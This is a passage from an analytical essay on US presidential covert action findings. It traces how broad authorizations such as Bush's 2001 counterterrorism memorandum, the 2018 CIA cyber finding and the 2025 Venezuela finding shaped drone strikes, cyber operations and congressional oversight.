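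Nobody consulted Bush about the Yemen strike itself. He had granted Tenet's request to act without his "sign-off each time", as he confirms in a memoir passage quoted by Woods (2012) of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Lieutenant General Michael DeLong, deputy head of the military's Central Command, gave the final order. He later recalled that Tenet asked him by phone whether he would order the strike, and that he agreed while watching the car on a video screen. By his account the exchange took a few sentences, so it was hardly a fresh review of whether to kill al-Harethi.

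The legal reasoning had also changed since 1998, when Clinton's lawyers relied on self-defense. Bush administration officials classed al-Qaeda operatives as enemy combatants, whom the United States could lawfully attack because they belonged to the group. That argument covers many more people, including those who pose no immediate danger. Harold Koh, a former State Department official, asked Risen and Johnston what evidence would prove someone's warlike intentions and "who sees that evidence before any action is taken?"

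One of the dead, Kamal Derwish, was a US citizen. According to CBS News, the finding made no exception for Americans, so officials considered permission to kill them "understood rather than specifically described". The officials said any decision to strike an American would be made at the highest levels, perhaps by the president. That safeguard failed in this first case because the CIA did not know Derwish was in the car, so nobody made such a decision about him.

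Radsan (2009), who had spent two years as a CIA lawyer, thought a president could delegate much of the power of commander in chief, unlike the power to veto a bill or pardon a criminal. But in *An Overt Turn on Covert Action*, he also thought a one-sentence finding that authorized comprehensive covert action against al-Qaeda would break the 1991 law, because Congress expected some detail about the types of action and the countries involved.

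Section 3093 does not state either requirement, and a 12-page memorandum might have satisfied Radsan anyway. It is harder to answer his other objection, that a single worldwide program defeats the purpose of having the president deliberate on each significant foreign policy decision. The first missile strike in a country where the United States was not at war was surely such a decision, and Bush had approved it only in general terms, more than a year earlier.

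### Pakistan and people without names

The next covert drone strike was in Pakistan in June 2004, and another followed eleven months later. Covert strikes then became much more frequent, and in November 2012 Woods counted six times as many in Pakistan under Obama as under Bush.

The memorandum's connection to the Pakistan campaign is a strong inference. Officials had described its authority as worldwide, and the same agency was using the same weapon against the same enemy. Bush may also have signed a further memorandum of notification for Pakistan, since the executive branch's own rules had long called for one when an operation moved into a new country. If he did, it is not public.

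From 2008, according to later press accounts, the CIA also attacked people in Pakistan whom it could not name. In these "signature strikes," it fired because a pattern of behavior suggested militant activity. Such evidence can show that a group of men is probably armed and moving like fighters, but it is much weaker than the clear and convincing evidence against a particular person that officials had described in 2002.

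It is unclear whether anyone recorded this change in a new MON. The government could have treated it as a different way of choosing targets in an existing campaign. Neither the statute's six factors nor the executive's list of occasions for an MON includes the standard of evidence. Risk to life is one of the six factors, and a lower standard makes the CIA more likely to kill the wrong people, but officials who trusted the method could have denied that the risk had grown.

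In April 2012 the Obama administration allowed such strikes in Yemen too. Common Dreams' *Obama Approves Expanded Drone War in Yemen* (2012) includes an argument that Obama should return to Congress for express approval before escalating there. The memorandum already applied everywhere, so he could use it without that approval.

Three years later a signature strike in Yemen killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, who led al-Qaeda there and was its second-in-command worldwide. The 2015 news report *CIA didn't know strike would hit al-Qaeda leader* cites US officials who admitted that the agency had not known he was among the targets. Supporters of signature strikes could cite his death as a success, but the CIA had authorized the attack without knowing whether it would kill anyone important.

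### What the counts include

Estimates of the number of strikes vary widely, partly because researchers counted different things. Human Rights Watch (2013) cites 81 targeted killing operations in Yemen by the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command, one in 2002 and the rest from 2009 on. Its count includes attacks by warplanes and cruise missiles, and it puts the number of combatants and civilians killed at 473 or more. *License to Kill* (2013), by the human rights group Alkarama, counts between 134 and 234 US military operations in Yemen from November 2002 to July 2013.

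Woods reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had identified at least 2,800 and perhaps as many as 4,100 people killed by covert drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia over ten years.

These totals do not separate strikes that depended on the memorandum from military strikes that could rely on the public authorization for war. Nobody outside the government can say with confidence how many people have died under Bush's 2001 decision.

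### The teams that never killed anyone

The CIA also wanted to kill al-Qaeda leaders at close range. Ignatius (2009), in *Why did the CIA kill its assassins plan?*, traces the idea to the agency's counterterrorism center soon after September 11. Some targets lived in friendly countries, where the CIA could not use missiles and normally worked with the local security service, and the center wanted to be able to act there alone.

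Tenet's staff explored the plan and judged it impractical, but his successor, Porter Goss, revived it. The next director, Michael Hayden, concentrated on surveillance, on the understanding that the program "could develop into something else" if it found targets. Former officials told Ignatius that the CIA had trained a Lebanese team to kill those behind the 1983 Beirut bombings, which is more than the agency admitted in 1985. They also said the agency had discussed reviving this capability.

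According to the Los Angeles Times' *The CIA's assassination puzzle*, the agency spent seven years trying to work out how to get a team close to a target, hide the American role and bring the killers home. Its ambitions grew during that time, and some officials also wanted the teams to raid buildings that drones had hit and collect papers that might lead to bin Laden, since a missile destroys such evidence.

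Leon Panetta, Obama's first CIA director, learned of the program on June 23, 2009, and canceled it the same day, according to Fox News' *CIA Plan Envisioned Hit Teams Killing Al Qaeda Leaders*. The next day he told both intelligence committees, which had not known about it.

### Did Congress have to know?

Defenders of the silence argued, among other things, that the CIA already had the authority. CBS News, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes the plan as an attempt to carry out Bush's 2001 finding, and Ignatius notes that the finding had granted broad lethal authority. The ABA Journal's *Legal Strategy Backed a Secret CIA Program to Kill Al-Qaida Leaders* reports a slightly different version, in which the Bush administration contended that Congress had given the CIA broad authority after the attacks.

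This argument shows that the program was probably authorized, but not that the CIA could keep it from Congress. The law requires notice of significant undertakings that an existing finding already covers. If coverage by a finding excused the CIA from giving notice, this requirement would never apply.

Their other argument, that the program had never matured enough to report, is stronger. Intelligence agencies consider many ideas that come to nothing, and the committees could not usefully review all of them. A CIA spokesman described the program as "never fully operational". Representative Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee, said that Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, had agreed that no briefing was needed because the program never got off the ground.

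But a government official told Ignatius that for this program "money was spent, agents were recruited, teams were trained, people were deployed", and that one operation had gone embarrassingly wrong. Deploying people could cause diplomatic damage even if no one fired a shot.

Calling the work surveillance might not have freed the CIA from having to report it. A separate section of the 1991 law requires reports on significant *anticipated* intelligence activities other than covert action. Radsan quotes the drafters as explaining that these include "important new program initiatives". The CIA could still have argued that the program was not significant, but it could not have argued that the report could wait simply because the work was unfinished.

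Panetta told lawmakers that Vice President Cheney had instructed the CIA not to tell Congress about the program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House committee investigating secret CIA counter-terrorism plan*. Former Bush officials disputed this, saying Cheney had only encouraged the agency, early on, to wait until it was clear the effort would go forward. Even by their account, the CIA could have delayed the briefing for as long as it kept reconsidering the plan, which it did for most of eight years.

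The House committee had previously said that agencies violated the National Security Act by failing to report a different covert activity, even though the agencies called the failure inadvertent. It said this in its report on the 2008 intelligence bill, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains*.

Its public answer on the kill teams was much vaguer. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Reyes Statement on Completion of Committee Investigation* (2010) said that an inquiry covering Panetta's disclosure, among other matters, had examined sixteen cases over three administrations in which Congress did not get complete, timely and accurate information. Silvestre Reyes, the chairman, said that "certain individuals" had fallen short of the intelligence agencies' own standards. The report is classified, so it is not publicly known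 whether the committee concluded that the CIA had broken the law over this program, or whether it accepted either argument for staying silent.

### The amendments of October 2010

Congress had changed the rules before the inquiry ended. Reyes said the new law had largely enacted several of the report's recommendations, but much of the reform responded to an older complaint.

The House committee reported its bill on June 26, 2009, two days after Panetta's briefing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would have let the committees, instead of the president, decide when to restrict notice. Reyes explained in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010) that members thought presidents had too often limited notice to the Gang of Eight. The kill teams were a different problem, because the CIA had not disclosed them even to the Gang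 of Eight.

A Senate bill approved that July came closer. It would have required the executive to report any change to a covert action finding, significant or not, and barred spending on intelligence activities that the committees had not been told about. The spending rule would have given the CIA good reason to disclose the teams as soon as it started paying for them.

The Obama administration threatened to veto the notice provisions. After three months of negotiation, the two committees and the White House agreed on the compromise set out in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010* (2010). Obama signed the law on October 7, 2010.

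It still let the president decide when to limit notice, and it kept the word "significant," with the six factors as a guide. Notice of a significant change or undertaking must now be in writing. In 1984, a written notice would have given the senators more to check than Casey's one obscure sentence about the mining. The president must also record which members received a restricted notice and when. Agencies must provide the legal basis for a covert action if a committee asks for it.

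Under the new factors, a plan to shoot people in friendly countries would look significant, because it risks deaths and serious diplomatic damage. But the law still doesn't specify when preparation under an existing finding becomes an "undertaking," so an agency could again argue that its program was not ready.

The Senate committee wrote that the changes "do not alter the fundamental compact" between the branches and should be read only as requirements to put certain things in writing and provide legal information.

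Another part of the compromise, which may have addressed the dispute more directly, required the head of each intelligence agency to certify every year that the agency had kept the committees fully informed, or to explain why it could not. A director who knew about an undisclosed program would have to make a formal statement about it instead of leaving the question to the next director. The requirement would not help if the director had not heard of the program, as Panetta had not during his first months in the job.

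Congress did not use the bill to regulate targeted killing itself. During the House debate in February 2010, Hoekstra complained that the majority had refused to consider an amendment that would have set up a process for authorizing and reporting covert actions that might kill a targeted US citizen.

### Rules the next president can change

Congress left the choice of targets to the executive, so the amount of separate review has depended largely on the president. Review was much closer under Obama than in 2002. Jo Becker and Scott Shane of The New York Times, quoted by the news site IVN, found that he signed off on every strike in Yemen and Somalia and on the riskier ones in Pakistan, about a third of the total there, leaving the rest to other officials.

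In 2013 Obama set written standards for strikes away from active battlefields, and his administration signaled that it would phase out signature strikes. But it eased its guidelines for Yemen in 2015, after the US-backed government there collapsed, and the strike that killed al-Wuhayshi took place under the looser guidelines.

President Trump stepped back from strike decisions soon after taking office in 2017. emptywheel's *Are Covert Ops Spinning Free from Presidential Findings Again* (2017) argues that this endangered the CIA as well as the people it targeted. If the White House can deny responsibility for a strike, the agency may take the blame, as it did when Bush's finding let it set its own policy on interrogation. Later that year Trump replaced Obama's standards with rules that let agencies act within an approved plan for a country without referring each target to senior officials.

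President Biden tightened the process again in 2022. Under the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, an agency first needs a plan for each country that names the groups it wants to target, the legal basis and how long the approval should last. Lawyers and officials from several departments review the plan before the president decides whether to approve it. The agency must then submit the names of the people it wants to kill. The president can approve a target only if the person belongs to a targetable terrorist group and poses a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Officials review the approvals every year.

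Before firing, the agency must judge that capture is not feasible. It must also be nearly certain that no civilians will be hurt.

This review is much more demanding than the one the CIA faced in 2002, but it has exceptions. The rules do not apply where the president declares an area of active hostilities. An agency can also ask for a "variance" to strike people it has not identified by name, and the president can approve variances in advance as part of a country plan. Signature strikes therefore remain possible, sometimes without a new presidential decision.

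The 2022 policy also requires more notice to Congress than the statute does. The agency must notify congressional leaders and the heads of the main committees whenever it carries out an operation, so they would learn of each strike in a long campaign even if the executive considered all the strikes one undertaking.

These limits do not bind a later president. In February 2025, according to press reports, the second Trump administration relaxed restrictions on military commanders' authority to order strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. Those reports concerned the military, so they do not show what rules now apply to the CIA.

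A president can loosen the CIA's rules without changing the 2001 memorandum. The memorandum has probably granted more authority than the policies governing its use have allowed, so removing a policy lets the agency use more of the authority it already has. The statute would require specific written notice of the resulting strikes only if the president judged them a significant undertaking. The broader promise to tell Congress about every operation would offer little protection because it is part of the policy the president would be replacing.

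## Two recent findings: cyber operations in 2018 and Venezuela in 2025

In 2018 President Trump moved decisions about hacking from the White House to the agencies, roughly as he had done with drone strikes the year before. For the CIA's covert cyber operations, he did this by signing a new finding. In 2025 he signed another, on Venezuela. The government has not released either finding, so most of what is publicly known about them comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

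### A finding built around a method

Yahoo News revealed the 2018 finding in July 2020, citing former US officials. The story's lead reporter summarized it in Axios' *The CIA's new license to cyberattack*. Chesney's analysis for the legal site Lawfare, *The CIA, Covert Action and Operations in Cyberspace* (2020), describes the finding as a blanket authorization that let the CIA run cyber operations against certain adversaries without seeking NSC approval for each one.

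Most earlier findings specified an aim or an enemy and left the CIA some choice of means. Reagan's December 1981 finding, for example, concerned a war against Nicaragua, and Bush's 2001 memorandum concerned terrorists. The 2018 finding instead specifies a means, hacking, and authorizes it in advance against several governments.

The contrast is only partial. The finding names four countries (Russia, China, Iran and North Korea), and the law would still require it to support an identifiable foreign policy objective. Carter's worldwide findings also covered a familiar set of methods. But no single crisis connects these four countries, and the finding mainly added freedom to use one kind of tool against any of them.

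According to Chesney, the finding may also cover other states and non-state groups, but the conditions for adding them as targets are not public. If a target must first have hacked the United States, the finding is fairly narrow, but if it only has to threaten US interests, almost any hostile government or group could qualify.

The CIA did not need this finding to break into foreign networks and copy files, because intelligence gathering is not covert action. The former officials said the new powers were for actions such as destroying an adversary's infrastructure or publishing its secrets.

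They also said the finding loosened restrictions on wiping or leaking a foreign bank's data. Earlier administrations had refused to do either because other governments might retaliate against American banks, and Treasury officials had objected especially strongly. The finding also lowered the standard of proof for attacking a media organization, charity or religious institution that the CIA believes is secretly working for a hostile intelligence service. As with signature strikes in Pakistan, a lower standard makes the agency more likely to hit the wrong target, which here might be a genuine newspaper or charity.

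Another reported change removed or weakened a ban on operations that might damage critical infrastructure, such as petrochemical plants. Chesney thinks the finding might only let the CIA plant malicious code in advance, for use if an adversary attacks American infrastructure first, and probably does not let the agency blow up such plants at will. That reading is plausible but is not based on any released text. Even planting code carries some risk, because a government that discovers it may reasonably fear that an attack is coming.

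### What the CIA did with it

By July 2020 the CIA had reportedly carried out more than a dozen operations under the finding. Former officials told Yahoo News that the agency had put stolen Russian and Iranian data online, a tactic that Russian intelligence had used against the Democratic National Committee in 2016. The story suggested that the CIA was behind two particular leaks but did not firmly attribute them to the agency. Chesney notes that some operations had physical effects, although the story did not claim that any of these hit civilian critical infrastructure.

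Some of the cyberattacks on Iran must have rested on authority older than the 2018 finding, because Axios reports that the CIA disrupted Iranian infrastructure "throughout Trump's term", which began in January 2017. The former officials acknowledged that the CIA relied on a generous reading of older authorities as well as on the new finding. They also said the agency already had more legal room to act against Iran than against the other three countries.

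Some senior officials hoped this pressure would make Iran's government collapse, but according to one former official, Trump wanted Iran to negotiate. The cyber finding could serve either aim, so officials who disagreed about the purpose of a CIA attack could still have supported it, much as Reagan's officials armed the contras for different reasons.

### From a year to a few weeks

Before 2018, the CIA had to take each covert cyber proposal through the NSC's usual screening, perhaps with extra scrutiny because it involved hacking. Approval could take a year or more. Under the finding, one former official said, a proposal could go "from idea to approval in weeks". The CIA decided on many proposals itself, without going through the NSC.

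The rule that the NSC must consider each proposed covert action was presumably not an obstacle, because the administration could treat the finding as the covert action and each later hack as a way of carrying it out. It would still have had to notify the intelligence committees in writing of any significant undertaking. A destructive attack on a foreign bank would very likely qualify, because it could seriously damage diplomatic relations. The number of operations the CIA reported as significant is not public.

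Chesney, a law professor, thinks the long delays strongly suggest that some change was necessary. A cyber operation can depend on a flaw in the target's software, and the opportunity may disappear while officials are debating. Some former officials welcomed the finding as overdue, and others thought a Democratic administration would have made many of the same changes.

Some of the former officials feared that faster decisions with less outside scrutiny would lead the CIA to take unwise risks. Chesney replies that the story identified no notable failure or abuse and no violation of US law. That is mildly reassuring, but two years is a short time, and outsiders would learn of a failed secret operation only if someone leaked it or the target complained.

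The length of the old reviews is also weaker evidence against them than it seems, because some of the delay came from real disagreement. For example, when the Treasury Department kept blocking attacks on banks, the review was working as intended, and a faster one might have reached the same answer. The administration could have given the NSC a deadline of a few weeks. Instead, it let the CIA bypass the departments most likely to know the drawbacks of a particular attack.

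### The military's way around a finding

The armed forces also carry out secret cyber operations, which usually need no finding. In August 2018 Congress classified "clandestine" military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which the law excludes from its definition of covert action.

The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* defines the operations it covers as those carried out in secret and meant to be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. The covert action statute uses nearly the same words, but applies them to the US role. An operation that stays hidden also hides its sponsor, so without this provision many of these operations could have counted as covert action. The operation must also serve one of several broad purposes, such as defending against cyberattacks or carrying out a plan that the president or defense secretary has directed.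 It can take place where there are no hostilities. For military cyber operations, Congress dropped the Senate committee's 1991 conditions that hostilities be under way or planned and that the government acknowledge its overall role.

The White House also loosened its own controls in August 2018, through National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020) that the memorandum lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" over time-sensitive cyber operations to the defense secretary. In another Lawfare analysis, *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace* (2020), Chesney adds that the delegation focused on operations below the level of a use of force, or of death, destruction or significant economic harm.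 The exact terms were classified, so it was unclear how strictly the Pentagon interpreted "time-sensitive."

If those descriptions are accurate, the military's delegation was narrower than the CIA's in one respect. Former officials said the CIA finding covered destructive attacks, but a destructive military operation would seem to fall outside the usual NSPM-13 delegation and need the president's specific approval.

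The two routes also lead to different committees in Congress:

| | CIA operation under the 2018 finding | Secret military cyber operation |
|---|---|---|
| Is a finding required? | Yes | Generally no |
| Who can approve it? | Often the CIA itself, according to former officials | The defense secretary, within the authority the president delegates |
| Which committees hear of it? | Intelligence | Armed services and appropriations |
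| When do they hear? | Before a significant undertaking, unless the president delays notice | Within 48 hours after a sensitive operation, and in quarterly briefings |

The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* sets the 48-hour deadline. Members of Congress who are notified after an operation have no chance to object beforehand, but the test for what must be reported is firmer than the covert action statute's six factors, which the president need only consider. The test covers operations with a medium or high probability of political retaliation or unintended detection, or with medium or high collateral effects.

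The U.S. Code exempts covert action from the 48-hour rule, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the armed services committees oversee traditional military activities even when they are secret. Different committees could therefore oversee two nearly identical attacks on the same Russian server, depending on whether the CIA or the military carried them out. An administration might be tempted to choose between the two to avoid a difficult committee, although no public evidence shows that this has happened.

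The military route includes some internal review. Ney describes Pentagon lawyers asking where a target is, what it is used for and whether an attack would affect civilians. They also check each operation against the president's specific authorizations and NSPM-13. But these lawyers work for the department that will carry out the operation, and diplomats or Treasury officials may see different risks.

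The Biden administration considered adding oversight and bringing more agencies back into the process. Representative Mike Gallagher opposed the plans, arguing after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that the military needed to keep its ability to act quickly (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges president to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*).

The model has since spread to law enforcement. Trump signed a memorandum on August 12, 2026, meant to help federal law enforcement use cyber tools against criminal organizations abroad, according to Reuters' *Trump signed memo to allow use of cyber tools* (2026). A law firm's alert, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, finds that the memorandum's approval process resembles that of NSPM-13 in many respects. The definition of covert action also excludes traditional law enforcement, but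 it is less clear that a secret attack on computers abroad would count as traditional.

### The Venezuela finding

On October 15, 2025, Trump confirmed that he had authorized the CIA to act in Venezuela, after The New York Times reported it earlier that day. The report, reprinted as Associated Press' *Trump administration authorizes covert CIA action in Venezuela* (2025), cites multiple unnamed officials who said the finding allowed lethal operations in Venezuela and "a range of operations in the Caribbean". They said the CIA could act against President Nicolás Maduro or his government, alone or as part of a larger military operation.

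Older authorizations allowed the CIA to work with Latin American governments on security, including with Mexico against drug cartels, but not to carry out lethal operations directly. Because of those limits, the CIA seems to have had to go back to the president when the job changed, which is how Stansfield Turner thought narrow findings should work.

Trump gave two reasons for the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025). He said Venezuela's leaders had emptied their prisons into the United States and that drugs were coming from the country. He would not say whether he had authorized the CIA to overthrow Maduro, but officials had privately said the goal was to remove him.

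This resembles the dispute over Reagan's stated aims in Nicaragua. If the Venezuela finding mentions only drugs and migration, officials could argue that removing Maduro would serve both aims, an argument they would not need if the finding mentions his removal.

Trump confirmed the authorization but did not say how the CIA meant to use it. Elliott Abrams, who ran Venezuela policy at the State Department in Trump's first term, suggested in the Daily Herald's *Trump says he has authorized covert CIA action in Venezuela* that the agency might infiltrate the armed forces or try to frighten Maduro into exile. Some congressional aides also thought the CIA plans might be a psychological operation. Trump's unusual openness fits that theory, because Maduro would have to hear about a threat to be frightened by it.

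### Which operations needed the finding?

From September 2025, the US military attacked boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. These strikes were the best-known part of the campaign, but they almost certainly did not rest on the finding. *Trump said to authorize CIA plans for covert action in Venezuela* (Pager, Barnes and Schmitt, 2025) reported that November that the military had carried out 21 known strikes and killed at least 83 people.

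Current and former officials told The Washington Post that Special Operations units carried out the first five strikes under Defense Department command. CIA staff helped track boats but, according to one former official, did not decide which to hit. The administration announced the attacks and told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. This justification for the strikes, which many legal experts reject, is separate from the finding.

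The CIA also sent more staff to the Caribbean and Central America. People familiar with the deployment said the staff were there to gather intelligence, which would not have required a finding.

In November, Pager and colleagues reported that Trump had approved CIA plans for covert measures inside Venezuela. Their sources did not know what the measures were or when they would begin, but sabotage and cyber, psychological or information operations seemed possible. The plans probably rested on the October finding, but unlike the Yemen strike of 2002, they also received a further decision from the president. It is not publicly known whether the White House recorded that decision in an MON.

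The clearest known use of the finding was a CIA drone strike on a dock in Venezuela around December 24. The New York Times (2025) reported, citing people briefed on the mission, that officials believed a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua, was storing drugs there. The strike was the first known US operation inside the country since the pressure campaign began. The newspaper mentioned Trump's earlier authorization but did not say the strike depended on it. The evidence still strongly suggests that it did, because the CIA carried out the attack and its older authorities in the region reportedly did not allow lethal operations.

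Trump described the strike in public, although he did not mention the CIA. If the government had planned from the start to acknowledge its role, the strike would not have met the definition of covert action, and the CIA would have needed another legal basis. More likely, Trump revealed an operation that the agency had expected to keep secret.

In January 2026, US special forces captured Maduro and his wife in Caracas, and the United States unsealed drug and terrorism charges against them. Much of the evidence for the CIA's role is on the record. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, credited CIA cyber operations with a "flawless intelligence picture" that helped the troops find Maduro (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*).

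Neither part of the mission as Ellis described it would have needed the finding, because the CIA gathered intelligence and the military carried out a raid that the government openly acknowledged. If CIA hackers also disrupted Venezuelan systems, the finding might have covered that work, or lawyers might have treated it as routine support to a military operation. Ellis did not discuss the legal authority.

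### What members of Congress said

The Associated Press reports only that the executive briefs select members of Congress on such authorizations and that those members cannot disclose them. It is therefore unclear whether the intelligence committees learned of the November plans or the dock strike beforehand.

Members of Congress could speak more freely about the military campaign. In September 2025 the leading Democrats on the national security committees complained that Trump had "failed to state a clear military objective" in Venezuela. According to Straight Arrow News' *Trump signals escalation of US conflict with Venezuela*, lawmakers asked for unedited video of the boat strikes and the legal basis for them. A Senate measure that would have required approval for new attacks narrowly failed.

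Pager and colleagues report that military officials told Congress in closed meetings that the boats were carrying cocaine, whereas Trump had said fentanyl. This gave members information they could use to challenge his public claim. But the meetings concerned strikes outside the finding, so they are weak evidence of how much the CIA disclosed about its own operations.

### Limiting the method or the place

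The Venezuela finding limits where the CIA can kill but, as officials described it, gives the agency wide choice of method. The cyber finding limits the method but allows more freedom over place and purpose.

A limit on method offers some protection, since the CIA could not fire a missile at a dock under a finding that authorizes only hacking. But hacking ranges from leaking a spy agency's emails to damaging an oil refinery, so an operation can become much more dangerous while remaining a cyber operation. The finding would need separate limits on damage to prevent such escalation.

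A finding for one country also has a more natural end. Once US forces had captured Maduro, the authority to act against him had lost much of its purpose, even if the finding remained in force. The 2018 cyber finding has no comparable end point, because Russia, China, Iran and North Korea will probably remain US adversaries for a long time and the CIA will continue to have uses for hacking.

The difference in later review had more to do with Trump's choices. He wanted the CIA to decide on cyber operations by itself, but he followed Venezuela closely and approved plans after signing the finding. He could have reversed those arrangements without changing what either finding covered. A campaign against one government may attract more presidential attention than a dozen separate hacks, but section 3093 does not guarantee it.

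Even a geographic limit can be unclear. On December 5, 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that the people behind the Maduro operation were now working on Cuba, according to *Director de la CIA* (2026) in the Peruvian newspaper Gestión. He urged Cuba's leaders to avoid Maduro's fate. Cuba is in the Caribbean, where the 2025 finding reportedly allows "a range of operations", but officials described its targets as Maduro and his government. A covert campaign against Cuba's leaders would probably need a new finding, or at least an MON, unless another finding already covers it. If Ratcliffe meant only planning or intelligence gathering, the CIA would not need either yet.

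## What the cases share, and how a finding can be limited

Officials went back to the president most often when a finding named something specific, such as a person, a partner force or a permitted use of force. Clinton signed a new memorandum for nearly every group that might capture bin Laden. When a finding named only a broad aim, such as fighting terrorism, or a method, such as hacking, officials below the president could usually decide on the next step.

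| Authority | What it named | Who approved the next operation | What forced a fresh decision | What Congress learned, and when | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide findings, 1976–80 | Broad aims, with no country | The CIA and the State Department | Higher risk or cost, or a specific country; from 1978, any new activity | New initiatives, typically within 48 hours under Carter | Carter merged Ford's findings into one |
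| Ethiopia, 1980 | Opposition to one government's pro-Soviet character | A cabinet-level committee | The cost of a plan the committee had not seen | Not public | Not public |
| Nicaragua, 1981–84 | Paramilitary operations; from 1983, support for rebels and pressure to negotiate | Casey or the White House | The Senate committee's refusal of money in 1983 | The mining, weeks after it began | Congress cut off the money |
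| Counterterrorism, 1984–86 | Terrorist groups | Unclear; Casey promised a second finding before any strike | Committee objections to the good-faith clause | The 1984 text, after a newspaper report | Reagan rescinded the first finding and replaced the second; the third became the basis for Bush's memorandum |
| Clinton's memoranda, 1998–2000 | Bin Laden, his associates and particular partners | The president | A new partner or wider permission to kill | Leaders received a briefing on the December 1998 text | Bush replaced them |
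| Memorandum of September 17, 2001 | People who posed a serious threat or were planning terrorism | The CIA, then whoever each president's policy required | Presidential policy | The text within a day, by Rizzo's account; the kill teams after almost eight years | Obama ended CIA detention; the rest outlasted it |
| Cyber finding, 2018 | Hacking, against four countries and perhaps others | Often the CIA | Not public | Not public | No known end |
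| Venezuela, 2025 | Lethal and other operations in one country and the Caribbean | Trump, at least for some plans | Older authorities did not let the CIA kill | Not public | No known end |

As far as the public record shows, none of these authorities expired on a set date. An authority stayed in force until a president or Congress acted to end it. The gaps in the table are mostly in the newest cases, so the pattern could look different once the government releases those texts.

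### How an authority grows

The existing wording already covered much of the operations' growth. The CIA extended its drone strikes from Afghanistan to Yemen, and later fired on people it could not name, without any publicly known change to the 2001 memorandum. An operation can expand this way without anyone breaking a rule, and an official who would object may never be asked to review the change.

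Officers can also exceed a finding's wording. The harbor mining is a likely example, since Casey had told Reagan that the finding no longer allowed paramilitary work. The interrogation program may be another, because the Senate study found no reference to interrogation in the 2001 memorandum. But broad wording makes such overreach hard to prove. When two officials objected that the 1981 finding did not cover aid to Pastora, Poindexter replied that it did, and the aid continued. Daugherty writes that members of Congress who like a program often try to push the CIA beyond what its finding authorizes.

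Finally, a president can widen the authority by amending it. Clinton did this when he added permission to kill bin Laden, and Bush's 2001 memorandum amended Reagan's 1986 finding. An amendment can authorize far more than the original did, but the president has to sign a written document, and the committees are supposed to receive it. Notice to Congress is most effective against this kind of growth and least effective when the old wording already covers a new operation.

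### The argument for broad drafting

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a broad finding. According to Daugherty, a new proposal under Clinton went through two committees inside the CIA, an interagency working group, a committee of deputies and a committee of cabinet members. As many as thirteen agencies took part at the interagency stage, and several of these groups commonly met more than once before agreeing. Radsan adds that a president has neither the time nor the expertise to spell out everything for the CIA's specialists.

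A new decision doesn't have to take that long, though. Clinton's Christmas Eve memorandum went from draft to signature in less than a week. Much of the delay comes from how presidents choose to run their reviews, and they could set a short deadline for urgent proposals.

The second argument is that a broad finding protects the officers who act under it, because an officer with clear authority from the president is less likely to face a prosecutor or a congressional committee alone. But this supports explicit wording rather than broad wording, since a vague sentence leaves an officer exposed if a later administration reads it differently. Stansfield Turner thought the CIA disliked narrow findings because they were a nuisance. Radsan suspects that this may have changed after Cuba, Chile and Iran-Contra, and that officers may now want findings as detailed as a company's securities filings, to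 protect them from civil and criminal liability.

Broad drafting might also reduce leaks, since fewer new documents have to circulate. Intelligence officials believe that the risk of a leak rises geometrically with the number of people who know a secret. Radsan illustrates this belief by saying that telling three more people multiplies the odds by about eight, but he offers no data for it. He also thinks the executive branch tends to exaggerate the danger of leaks from Congress and the importance of the operations it wants to protect, and to undervalue what legislators could contribute. Legislators are better placed than a president's own staff to judge what the public would accept if an operation became known, as most operations eventually do.

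A broad finding adds little secrecy if the executive follows the law, because the executive must still tell Congress about each significant undertaking.

### How far a president may delegate

Radsan imagines a president who names fifty members of al-Qaeda to be captured or killed and also lets the CIA go after "similarly situated persons." Radsan asks whether the CIA's director may then order a missile strike on someone who is not on the list or must go back to the president first.

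The Constitution sets only loose limits on what a president can delegate. A commander in chief can leave tactics to the generals or, like Lyndon Johnson in Vietnam, help choose the bombing targets. Radsan thinks some core decisions belong to the president alone, and doubts, for example, that Bush could have let Cheney decide whether to invade Iraq in 2003. Starting a covert war in another country looks more like a core decision, while killing one more member of a group the president has already chosen to attack looks more like a tactical one, even if the same finding covers both.

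Radsan finds a stricter limit in the 1991 law, which he thinks rules out one-sentence findings. In his reading, a finding must identify the types of action, explain why the foreign country matters, and show how the action fits the rest of US policy there. These details "could fit on a page, but not in a line". He also argues that the intelligence committees could not excuse a finding that was too thin, because two committees cannot waive a law made by the whole Congress and the president.

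The statute's text does not spell out this test, and even if the courts or Congress accepted it, it would identify only extreme cases. Radsan accepts that one president may cover in a single finding what another would split into two, and he describes a "twilight zone" between the clearly lawful and the clearly unlawful. His hypothetical finding with fifty names would probably be detailed enough for him, but its phrase about similar persons could let the CIA add hundreds more.

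Radsan argues that broad delegations to the CIA are more worrying than the broad powers Congress routinely gives regulators, because the stakes are higher and the outside checks are weaker. When the Federal Communications Commission makes a rule, the public can comment on the proposal, and a bad decision might give a radio license to the wrong company. A bad covert action can kill people or start a war, the public cannot comment, and the courts do not settle disputes over it between the president and Congress. If nobody outside can correct the delegation afterward, it makes sense to demand more detail at the start.

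Congress may not demand specific findings. Turner expected legislators to prefer them, but Radsan points out that cautious members might like broad ones, since they could then blame whoever decided the details if something went wrong. There is some precedent for this. Daugherty recounts that before Congress tightened its oversight in the mid-1970s, Senator John Stennis cut off a CIA briefer by telling him to go ahead with a program and adding, "I don't want to know."

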